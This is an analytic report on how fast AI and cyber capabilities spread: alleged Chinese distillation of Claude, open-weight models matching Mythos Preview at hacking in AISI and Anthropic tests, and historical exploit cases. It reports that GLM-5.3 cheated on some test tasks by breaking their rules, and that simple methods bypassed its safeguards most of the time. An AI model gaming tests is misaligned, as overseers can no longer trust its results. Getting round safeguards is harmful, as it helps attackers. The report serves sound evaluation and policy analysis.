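One possible explanation is that followers know which approach to pursue. OpenAI had to discover that long reasoning was worth the cost, whereas DeepSeek could see that it worked and concentrate on reproducing it. Pilz and colleagues add that unpublished methods still spread when employees change companies or when several teams discover the same thing. Training on public tests could also explain part of K2.5's score without any matching gain in ability. The last and most controversial possible explanation is distillation.

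### How much distillation contributes

Stanford had made Alpaca cheaply by training it on another model's answers. In 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of doing the same on a very large scale.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list in a joint advisory. The agencies say the companies hid their identities by going through resellers and "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

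Anthropic attributed further distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories that month. It linked one campaign, which involved 151 million exchanges, to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

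Large-scale distillation very probably took place. Two companies and three agencies have made similar accusations, and Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service. The accusers do have a stake in the claim, since the companies compete with those they accuse and the US government treats AI as a race with China.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI industry. The agencies write that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but a count of exchanges does not measure how much faster or cheaper.

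Whether this is a lot of data depends on the stage of training. If an average exchange contains 1,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges amount to about 150 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the 18 trillion on which, according to Cloutier and colleagues, Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B in 2024. But 151 million exchanges is nearly 3,000 times the number of examples Stanford used for Alpaca. Developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools mostly after this initial training, in a stage called post-training. That stage needs much less text, so distilled answers could make a big difference there.

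The commentator thezvi judges in *On Kimi K3* that K3 is closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and calls the model "somewhat distilled". We would expect this pattern if distillation mattered, but this is one person's impression of one model.

The blogger scaling01 found that since about August to October 2025, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index, despite having less computing power. But scaling01 does not think this is a good estimate of when large-scale distillation began, and the agencies date the campaigns to late 2024 or earlier. Easier catch-up or training towards the tests could also explain the faster improvement.

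A developer could measure how much distillation contributed to the catch-up by training the same model with and without the distilled data, but the accused companies have little reason to publish such a comparison. Until someone does, any figure is a guess. Distillation requires the stronger model's answers, so nobody can distil a model that its maker keeps entirely to itself, unless they steal it or its outputs.

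### From a data centre to a home computer

Most people cannot run the leading open models on their own computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, while a top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Users can rent the hardware, but the provider may notice what they are doing.

Smaller models improve too, because developers learn to get better performance from each parameter. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models' performance within a year or less. In practice, then, the access effect applies to running models as well as training them.

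Consistent with that finding, Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 145 on the ECI in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI's o3 passed that level. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 18 gigabytes, so it would fit on a gaming graphics card. Compression reduces accuracy somewhat, and small models' scores may depend even more on training for public tests, so the lag is probably longer than a year for difficult, unfamiliar work.

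### What a gap of a few months depends on

A developer can catch up with the best closed models without publishing its own model's weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 but offered Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, only through its own service. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed, although it has published the weights of many other Qwen models. Publishing weights attracts users and outside programmers but makes it harder to charge for access, so a developer's decision can change as its business does.

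Other companies have moved toward open weights. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, making it the best open-weight model from an American company. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

The gap is currently this short because a few Chinese companies release their weights. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Ergo was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers had kept all their weights private, the gap would therefore have been nearly six months instead of three. This would have lengthened only the open-release lag, not the replication lag, because Moonshot and its competitors would still have had their models.

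Closed-model companies also affect the measured gap by choosing when to release models. While they hold a model back for testing, open models appear to catch up, even though the real lead may be growing. Releasing the model makes the measured gap jump, but also lets competitors start to study and distil it. The closed-model companies can slow distillation by checking customers' identities and hiding the model's written reasoning, though this somewhat inconveniences legitimate users.

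## AI models that can hack: Mythos Preview and the open-weight models behind it

A lag of a few months matters most when defenders need that time to prepare, and hacking is the clearest case so far. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and write working exploits for them on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. In late August the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of a model that came close to it on one of Anthropic's tests.

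### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from commercial release, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). The model later found the attacks on HAWK and AES. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help.

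Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, so it gave defenders a head start through a programme called Project Glasswing. Participants included Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Amazon Web Services. Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

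The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on them.

The sceptics' best example is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This evidence is weaker, because recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it, and AISLE sells a competing service.

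Mozilla, however, thought Mythos Preview was as good as an elite security researcher, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws probably came from judging which ones were real and serious. That judgment matters because people have to check whatever a model reports and have limited time to do so.

### How long the exclusive period lasted

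Glasswing participants had the only model of this kind for between 18 days and nine weeks, depending on how closely another model must match it to count. An independent tester's log, raesene's *Pentest Tests* (2026), shows GPT-5.5 in use by 25 April, 18 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, tested both on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten attempts, the same number as an early version of Mythos Preview. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives* (2026) took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was less of a singular leap than Anthropic had suggested.

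But Glasswing participants had a stronger version. In AISI's May tests, a newer version completed the same network in six of ten attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GPT-5.5 never completed the second network (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*). By this stricter standard, the exclusive period lasted until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

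These dates apply to legitimate users. Public versions of the American models have safeguards that block many hacking requests, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploits. Anyone who wanted a comparable model without registration or monitoring had to wait for one with open weights.

| Who could use a comparable model | Model | Date in 2026 | Time since the announcement |
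|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders | Mythos Preview | 7 April | |
| OpenAI's customers, with safeguards | GPT-5.5 | By 25 April | 18 days |
| Anthropic's customers, with safeguards | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Anyone, with safeguards that are easy to bypass | GLM-5.3 | Late August | About 20 weeks |

### AISI's measurements in July

Before GLM-5.3 came out, AISI measured how far open-weight models trailed in hacking. It used 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally take an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

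Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

"The Last Ones" tests whether a model can sustain a long attack. The attack has 32 steps and involves about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11 and got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

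AISI compares these lags of 4 to 7 months with the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. Two other estimates from 2026 are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months using a separate set of 291 tasks.

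By mid-2026, open models were fewer months behind closed ones but, by a rough calculation, no closer in ability, because closed models were improving faster. AISI tracks the length of task that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. At the slower rate, a lag of 6 to 10 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models can. At the faster rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means they can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

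The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the 32-step network cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28 cents. At the narrow-task prices, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which would make up for some difference in skill. AISI calculated these costs from advertised prices, so an attacker's actual costs may differ.

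AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. In July they had no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the model began with access to the network. AISI has only a few of these networks, so it regards them as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring.

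### Open models reach the level of Mythos Preview

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the network "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so an open-weight model that could sometimes finish this network was available less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced.

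K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. In a test on 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, it never got an attacker's code to run on the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. An attacker using K3 would therefore have done better against networks with known weaknesses than against carefully maintained software.

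Z.ai closed much of that gap in August. It announced GLM-5.3 on the 14th and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security companies tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The new model came only two months after GLM-5.2. It has the same base, and all its gains come from post-training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests and that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". That surprise is a little hard to believe, since Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities.

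Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference could easily be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may want governments to worry about it, but has no obvious reason to exaggerate how quickly Z.ai caught up.

Barry found a larger gap. On Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, GLM-5.3 matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the release of its weights, they reached that level in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The two results are compatible if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at the kind of exploit Anthropic tested and weaker elsewhere. The model's test scores also need to be interpreted carefully. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests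 by the security company Irregular in which the model carried out multistage attacks but also broke the rules of some tasks to get the answer.

Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple methods that failed against Claude.

Moonshot took a different precaution with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company was unusually frank, for a launch announcement, about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits.

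The model could still attack networks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, which scores modestly above Mythos Preview on hacking tests. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. On one of these, "Doing Life", every machine had up-to-date software and real-time antivirus protection. K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest network, "Zero Energy".

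Ten attempts are too few to reveal a small difference between models. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The agreement across three networks makes it more likely that the models are similar, but one could still be noticeably more reliable than the other.

AISI had to test Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off, but the version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot offers customers refused nothing. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. If failed runs cost as much, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would spend about $140 per success.

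| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| "The Last Ones", average progress | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| "The Last Ones", at least one completion | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Less than 4 months |
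| Anthropic's exploit test | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Nearly 5 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | The closed frontier of early 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI's three new networks | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 5 months |

AISI concludes that the gap between open models and the frontier has "broadly held" since July, while the models anyone can download have become more capable. Open models have therefore kept pace with a frontier that moved unusually fast in the spring. By December, Anthropic had a more capable model than Mythos 5, so the last row does not show that open models had caught up with the frontier.

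### Turning Firefox's fixes into exploits

Most tests use old flaws or artificial networks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tried GLM-5.3 on current versions of Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a security fix as soon as Mozilla adds it to the code, which can be days or weeks before users receive it. During this "patch gap", an attacker can use the fix to find a flaw that still exists on users' computers.

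GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. An attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user merely visited a web page. Each exploit took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, although the team had described it to the model as a security exercise.

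The $1,000 excludes setup costs. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment and early trials. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome without success, although better instructions or a stronger model might have worked. A criminal might spend less than they did on Firefox but would still have to pay for some preparation.

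The six successes are also not independent results, because the exploits for the most recent versions all relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October, so similar exploits should now be harder to build. The experiment is still strong evidence that a downloadable model can do work that used to require considerable expertise or special access to a closed model. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do the same with Windows, whose source code is not public, but Ament and colleagues have not tried this with an open-weight model.

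The result matters for defenders because users cannot install a fix that Mozilla has written but not yet shipped. WannaCry, by contrast, spread 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used, and careful organisations had installed the update by then. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but Ament and colleagues think even this may be too slow. They recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them.

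### Has harm followed?

In April, Anthropic warned in its announcement that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe", and the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert collected these predictions in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) because the release of GLM-5.3 had tested them.

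In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3 became available to download, Lambert argued that little had visibly changed. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April, there would have been more attacks, but the world would have been "more or less fine". As of 6 October, Blanco had found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3.

Later that month, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities, including flaws in the programming platform GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October". The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and accepted that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and difficult period of adjustment. He added that he is not a security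 expert.

Black October is better evidence that more flaws were found than that more harm was done. A disclosure usually means that someone reported a flaw so that the software's maker could fix it, and defenders had the same models as attackers, plus Glasswing and a similar programme at OpenAI. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of these bugs without such models. Disclosure counts also do not show which model, if any, was used to find each flaw. Lambert mentions a suspected theft in late October of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, but thinks the cryptocurrency industry is a poor guide to new harms because hackers have been robbing it for years.

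An attack also takes more than an exploit. In Lambert's example, the Firefox study, attackers with the exploit still have to get people to visit the page and then make use of whatever they steal. These steps are complements to the exploit, like the test laboratories that Stuxnet's imitators lacked, but criminals have far more experience setting up fake websites than working with centrifuges. Coruna's users had already shown that criminals will take these steps once somebody supplies the exploits.

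It is therefore mildly reassuring about Mythos-level models that there was no known disaster by October, but a month or two is a short time. Symantec took three years to discover that Buckeye had been using the Equation Group's tools. Spies in particular have strong reasons to stay unnoticed, and a criminal group may need months to build a business around a new tool.

### Which models the attackers used

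The best-documented AI-assisted attacks involved closed models. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two Anthropic reports on attackers who used Claude: a criminal case of "vibe hacking" and what Anthropic called the first espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Both predate Mythos Preview. Attackers could therefore get substantial help from a closed service, despite its safeguards, well before open models were this capable.

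There is no comparable public case involving open-weight models, but there are experiments, warnings and a plausible motive. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' fears that GLM-5.2 would make automated hacking much cheaper. Saxe argues that privacy matters more to criminals than a small gain in a model's skill. No single task, such as writing an exploit, holds most of them back, but a private model could speed up many stages of their work at once, with no company watching.

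This privacy also distorts the evidence. Anthropic could report on attackers who used Claude because their requests passed through its computers. Z.ai has no record of what people do with downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. To trace an attack to one of those copies, investigators would need to seize the attacker's computers, find logs the attacker left exposed, or recognise patterns typical of the model in the code.

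## Why some capabilities spread faster than others

Investigators may need years to learn who has used GLM-5.3 and for what, and the records of the older cases have similar gaps. The table below therefore leaves a cell blank where the evidence doesn't support a lag. It lists capabilities by the date of their first demonstration and splits up several of the eight cases, because their parts spread at very different speeds. Both Stuxnet lags start at the worm's discovery in June 2010. EternalBlue has no row because the NSA has never said when it first had the exploit.

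| Capability | First demonstration | Replication lag | Open-release lag | Mass-use lag | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA encryption | 1973, secret | 3 years 4 months | 17½ years | About 21 years | Independent discovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974, secret | About 16 years | | | Independent discovery |
| Ransomware with public-key encryption | 1996, public | About 10 years | | About 19 years | Published method |
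| Breaking 512-bit RSA | 1999, public | At most 10 years | At most 10 years | 16 years, judging by price | Falling cost |
| Stuxnet's shortcut exploit | By 2008, secret | About 5 weeks | | | Copying |
| Stuxnet's sabotage of machinery | By 2010, secret | 6½ years, for a cruder attack | | None known after 16 years | Development by states |
| The Windows exploit behind Jian | By 2013, secret | About 15 months | Nearly 4 years | | Copying, then a leak |
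| Altered faces in video | 2016, public | 17 months, to a similar result | At most 18 months | 21 months | Independent development |
| Cloned voices | 2016, public | 5 months, at lower quality | 2 years 7 months | 6 years 2 months | Independent development |
| GPT-2 | 2019, public | 3½ months | 6 months | | Published method |
| GPT-3 | 2020, public | 7 months | 33 months | 30 months | Similar research, then a leak |
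| Images from text | 2022, public | 7 weeks | 4½ months | Less than 6 months | Similar research, then open weights |
| GPT-4 | 2023, public | | 16 months | | Open weights |
| Coruna's iPhone exploits | About 2023, secret | | | 2 to 2½ years | Probably resale |
| Mythos Preview's hacking | 2026, public | 18 days, by a lenient standard | 4 to 5 months, depending on the test | | Similar research, then open weights |

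### Finished tools and published methods

People who only want to use a capability get it much sooner from a finished tool than from a published method. AlphaFold 2 is the clearest comparison because DeepMind released both the program and the method in July 2021. Biologists could run the program at once, but outsiders needed another 16 months to train an equivalent. A programmer had LLaMA running on a laptop within a week of its leak, whereas a free encryption program based on RSA appeared fourteen years after the MIT memo on the method.

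In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out that training an algorithm can take a lot of hardware, but the finished algorithm is software and needs far less computing power to run. A published method is still more useful than finished software to a rival who wants to build something better, or to an attacker whose exploit has stopped working.

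People don't always reuse a finished tool, even when it is public. Stuxnet's exploit and sabotage code became public at the same time, in the same files. Criminals copied the exploit within weeks, but apparently nobody has ever reused the sabotage code. Neither publicity nor access can explain this difference, which arose because the exploit worked on almost any Windows computer and the sabotage code worked on only one kind of plant.

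### Know-how that does not fit in a file

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) gives two reasons why countries struggle to copy advanced weapons even after stealing the plans. A country needs "absorptive capacity", which includes laboratories, test sites and trained people suited to that kind of weapon. It also needs tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and cannot fully write down.

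Both needs have grown as weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. When a spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

Even the original maker of a technology can lose the tacit knowledge needed to make it. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, in The Washington Post, describes the US Navy's trouble reproducing Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads. The people who had made it in the 1980s had left without recording the details, and reproducing it cost $69 million and took more than a decade.

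This argument fits Stuxnet's sabotage function well. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, the cyber-conflict researcher Max Smeets says Stuxnet's makers needed nuclear scientists to make sure their test copy of the Iranian plant was accurate. The argument also fits the training of models like GPT-3, which required experienced engineers.

The argument that capabilities spread slowly when they depend on unwritten know-how fits finished AI models badly. Gilli and Gilli quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his coauthors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". But a model's weights hold the results of its developers' experience in a form that anyone can copy, even if nobody can explain it. People who downloaded LLaMA did not need to know how to train it. A model can also replace some of its user's expertise, as Mythos Preview did when it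 found the flaw in HAWK.

The Gillis argued partly against Emily Goldman and Richard Andres, who held that countries can imitate software quickly because it needs little capital or industry. The table supports Goldman and Andres on software that works by itself, and the Gillis on software that has to control particular machinery.

### Money and organisation

In Horowitz's theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of his 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, explains that nuclear weapons were very expensive but required little reorganisation, so more countries could acquire them as the cost fell. Suicide bombing required major organisational change, which Horowitz thinks is why older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it.

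GPT-2 and GPT-3 show the effect of cost, since OpenAI developed both models and published both methods. GPT-3 cost far more to copy. Its replication lag was only twice as long as GPT-2's, but its open-release lag was more than five times as long. Rich companies could still match GPT-3 quickly, but students and volunteers couldn't afford to. The first companies to succeed kept their weights private, so high cost delayed open release partly by leaving a few companies to decide whether to release a model.

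The method for attacking 512-bit RSA was public throughout, so the attacks spread mostly because computing became cheaper. That explains little about the spread of ransomware, which two researchers could already write and test on a Macintosh in the 1990s.

The organisational half of the theory helps explain GCHQ's behaviour. Horowitz recounts that the Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier but at first valued it almost entirely for launching planes to spot targets for its battleships. The United States and Japan, which had less invested in battleships, realised carriers could strike on their own. GCHQ likewise invented public-key encryption but overlooked digital signatures and the civilian market.

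Organisation may also explain why so few states have carried out attacks like Stuxnet. Smeets told Hear This Idea that many countries have set up military cyber commands since about 2010, but relatively few have used them to cause damage. In Germany and the Netherlands, such a command needs a mandate from parliament and cannot operate in peacetime. Smeets thinks this makes it harder to recruit, train and keep good people.

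The theory works less well for criminals. A new gang has no old bureaucracy to overcome, and encrypting a victim's files costs little, so according to the theory ransomware should have spread soon after 1996. Horowitz wrote mainly about armed forces and terrorist groups, and neither of his factors covers the permanent internet connections and payment systems that ransomware gangs needed.

Horowitz also expects technology with commercial uses to spread faster than purely military technology, because companies everywhere have a reason to copy it. The AI cases support this, but the encryption case supports it only partly, because commercial demand for encryption was weak until people began shopping online.

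### Unable or unwilling

A long lag can also mean that few people wanted the capability. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) argue that Horowitz, in his statistical study of 233 terrorist groups, assumed all the groups had the same interest in suicide bombing, and so treated every group that did not adopt it as unable to do so.

A reanalysis of Horowitz's study of which militant groups adopted suicide bombing added a rough measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group was fighting. With that measure included, Horowitz's main variable, the group's age, was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers usually attack fixed targets such as police stations, so armoured vehicles are a poor guide to motive. He may be right, but a study still has to account for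 motive somehow before it can conclude that groups that did not adopt a capability were unable to.

The same problem affects several rows of the table. Criminals could probably have written encrypting ransomware in the late 1990s, but they later made money from simpler programs that only locked the screen. Google could afford to build GPT-3 before OpenAI did but had other priorities.

Criminals may also have no need for industrial sabotage. In 2021 a ransomware gang caused the shutdown of a pipeline run by Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without any of the engineering that Stuxnet required. According to Smeets, the gang disrupted the billing system but never reached the systems that run the pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down itself, partly because it could no longer bill customers and partly to stop the malware from spreading.

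Failed attempts are the best evidence of whether a capability spread slowly because others couldn't copy it or because they didn't want to. Russia clearly wanted to damage Ukraine's power grid, but Industroyer failed to disable the protective devices, so technical difficulty explains at least some of the six-and-a-half-year delay after Stuxnet. For the type of ransomware described in 1996, the first well-known failures were Gpcode's weak keys in 2006, so probably few people had tried before then.

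### Does it help to know that something is possible?

After a public demonstration, rivals know that a capability is worth trying to develop. Judging from the table, this knowledge appears to matter a great deal. Academics who did not know of the secret work took more than three years to rediscover RSA and about sixteen to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, while companies matched GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 within months of their announcement.

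But the companies also had large budgets and knew much of the method, and some had already started. DeepMind was building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, so Gopher's seven-month lag does not show how much the news of GPT-3 helped. DeepSeek's R1, which followed o1-preview by about four months, is a better example of that effect, though distillation may also have helped.

The two secret discoveries also differ greatly from each other, probably because far more outsiders were working on key distribution than on ciphers like DES. The number of people already working on a problem may therefore matter more than whether they know it has a solution.

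Knowing that an attack was possible, or even how it worked, did little for people who lacked the other things needed to carry it out. Anyone who followed the news in 2010 knew that software could wreck centrifuges, and Young and Yung's 1996 paper explained how to hold files to ransom. The Gillis write in The Washington Post that stolen data helps most when a country is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left to solve. News that something works probably also helps most at that stage.

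### Theft and the short life of exploits

Theft and resale can spread exploits much faster than independent discovery. Ablon and Bogart's 2017 study examined a collection of flaws that their holders had kept secret, and outsiders had discovered only about 5.7% of them after a year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. At that rate, an outsider would have had about a 7% chance of finding the flaw behind Jian within fifteen months, but APT31 had a copy of the exploit by then.

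The 5.7% figure is uncertain. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the dataset is small and possibly unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public, which may differ from how often rival agencies found them in secret. The rate has probably risen since, because AI models can now find many flaws.

Theft made less difference to the spread of language models. The LLaMA leak in March 2023 let people run a model better than GPT-3 on their own computers, but Meta published Llama 2 that July, so the leak brought open release forward by about four months.

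In *A matter of time*, Smeets argues that cyberweapons lose their ability to cause harm unusually quickly. The speed depends on the flaw they exploit, how they reach the target, what they do there, and who is attacking and defending. He concludes that their short life favours great powers, and that it may explain why states use them less than they use spying tools.

An exploit can keep working after its first use. Hall and Rowe's *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* explains that the target must first detect the attack, identify the flaw, analyse the code, and then create and install a fix. Ablon and Bogart found that secret exploits last 6.9 years on average, while Brown, of the exploit supplier Exodus, told Motherboard that the average he had seen was closer to one year and the maximum three.

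Smeets's argument holds for governments' use of Coruna, but not for the criminals who were still using it long after Apple's fixes. Stuxnet's advantage of surprise was also short-lived. Iranian scientists at first thought the centrifuges had broken by accident, but Smeets expects they would now suspect a cyberattack immediately.

His argument does not extend to most of the other rows, because no update disables a face-swapping program or a downloaded language model.

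### Have the lags become shorter?

The replication lags in the table fall from years in the 1970s to weeks in 2026, but this does not show that capabilities in general now spread faster. The early rows are mostly secret discoveries and criminal methods, whereas the later rows are mostly public AI systems whose makers had wealthy competitors working on the same thing.

Even similar capabilities have spread at different speeds. In 2010, criminals copied Stuxnet's shortcut exploit within five weeks, while Coruna took about two years to reach them after 2023. The open-release lag was 6 months for GPT-2, 33 months for GPT-3 and 16 months for GPT-4. Some of the lags are also hard to compare, because the figure for the shortcut exploit is the time until it was copied, while the sixteen years for differential cryptanalysis is the time until it was independently discovered.

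Recent capabilities have also had little time to show a long lag. Suppose that half of all capabilities have always taken six months to spread and the other half ten years. In a list made in December 2026 of everything that had spread, the average lag would be more than five years for capabilities first shown before December 2016, but only six months for later ones, because the slow half would be missing. The average lag would seem to have fallen by about nine-tenths, although capabilities were spreading no faster than before.

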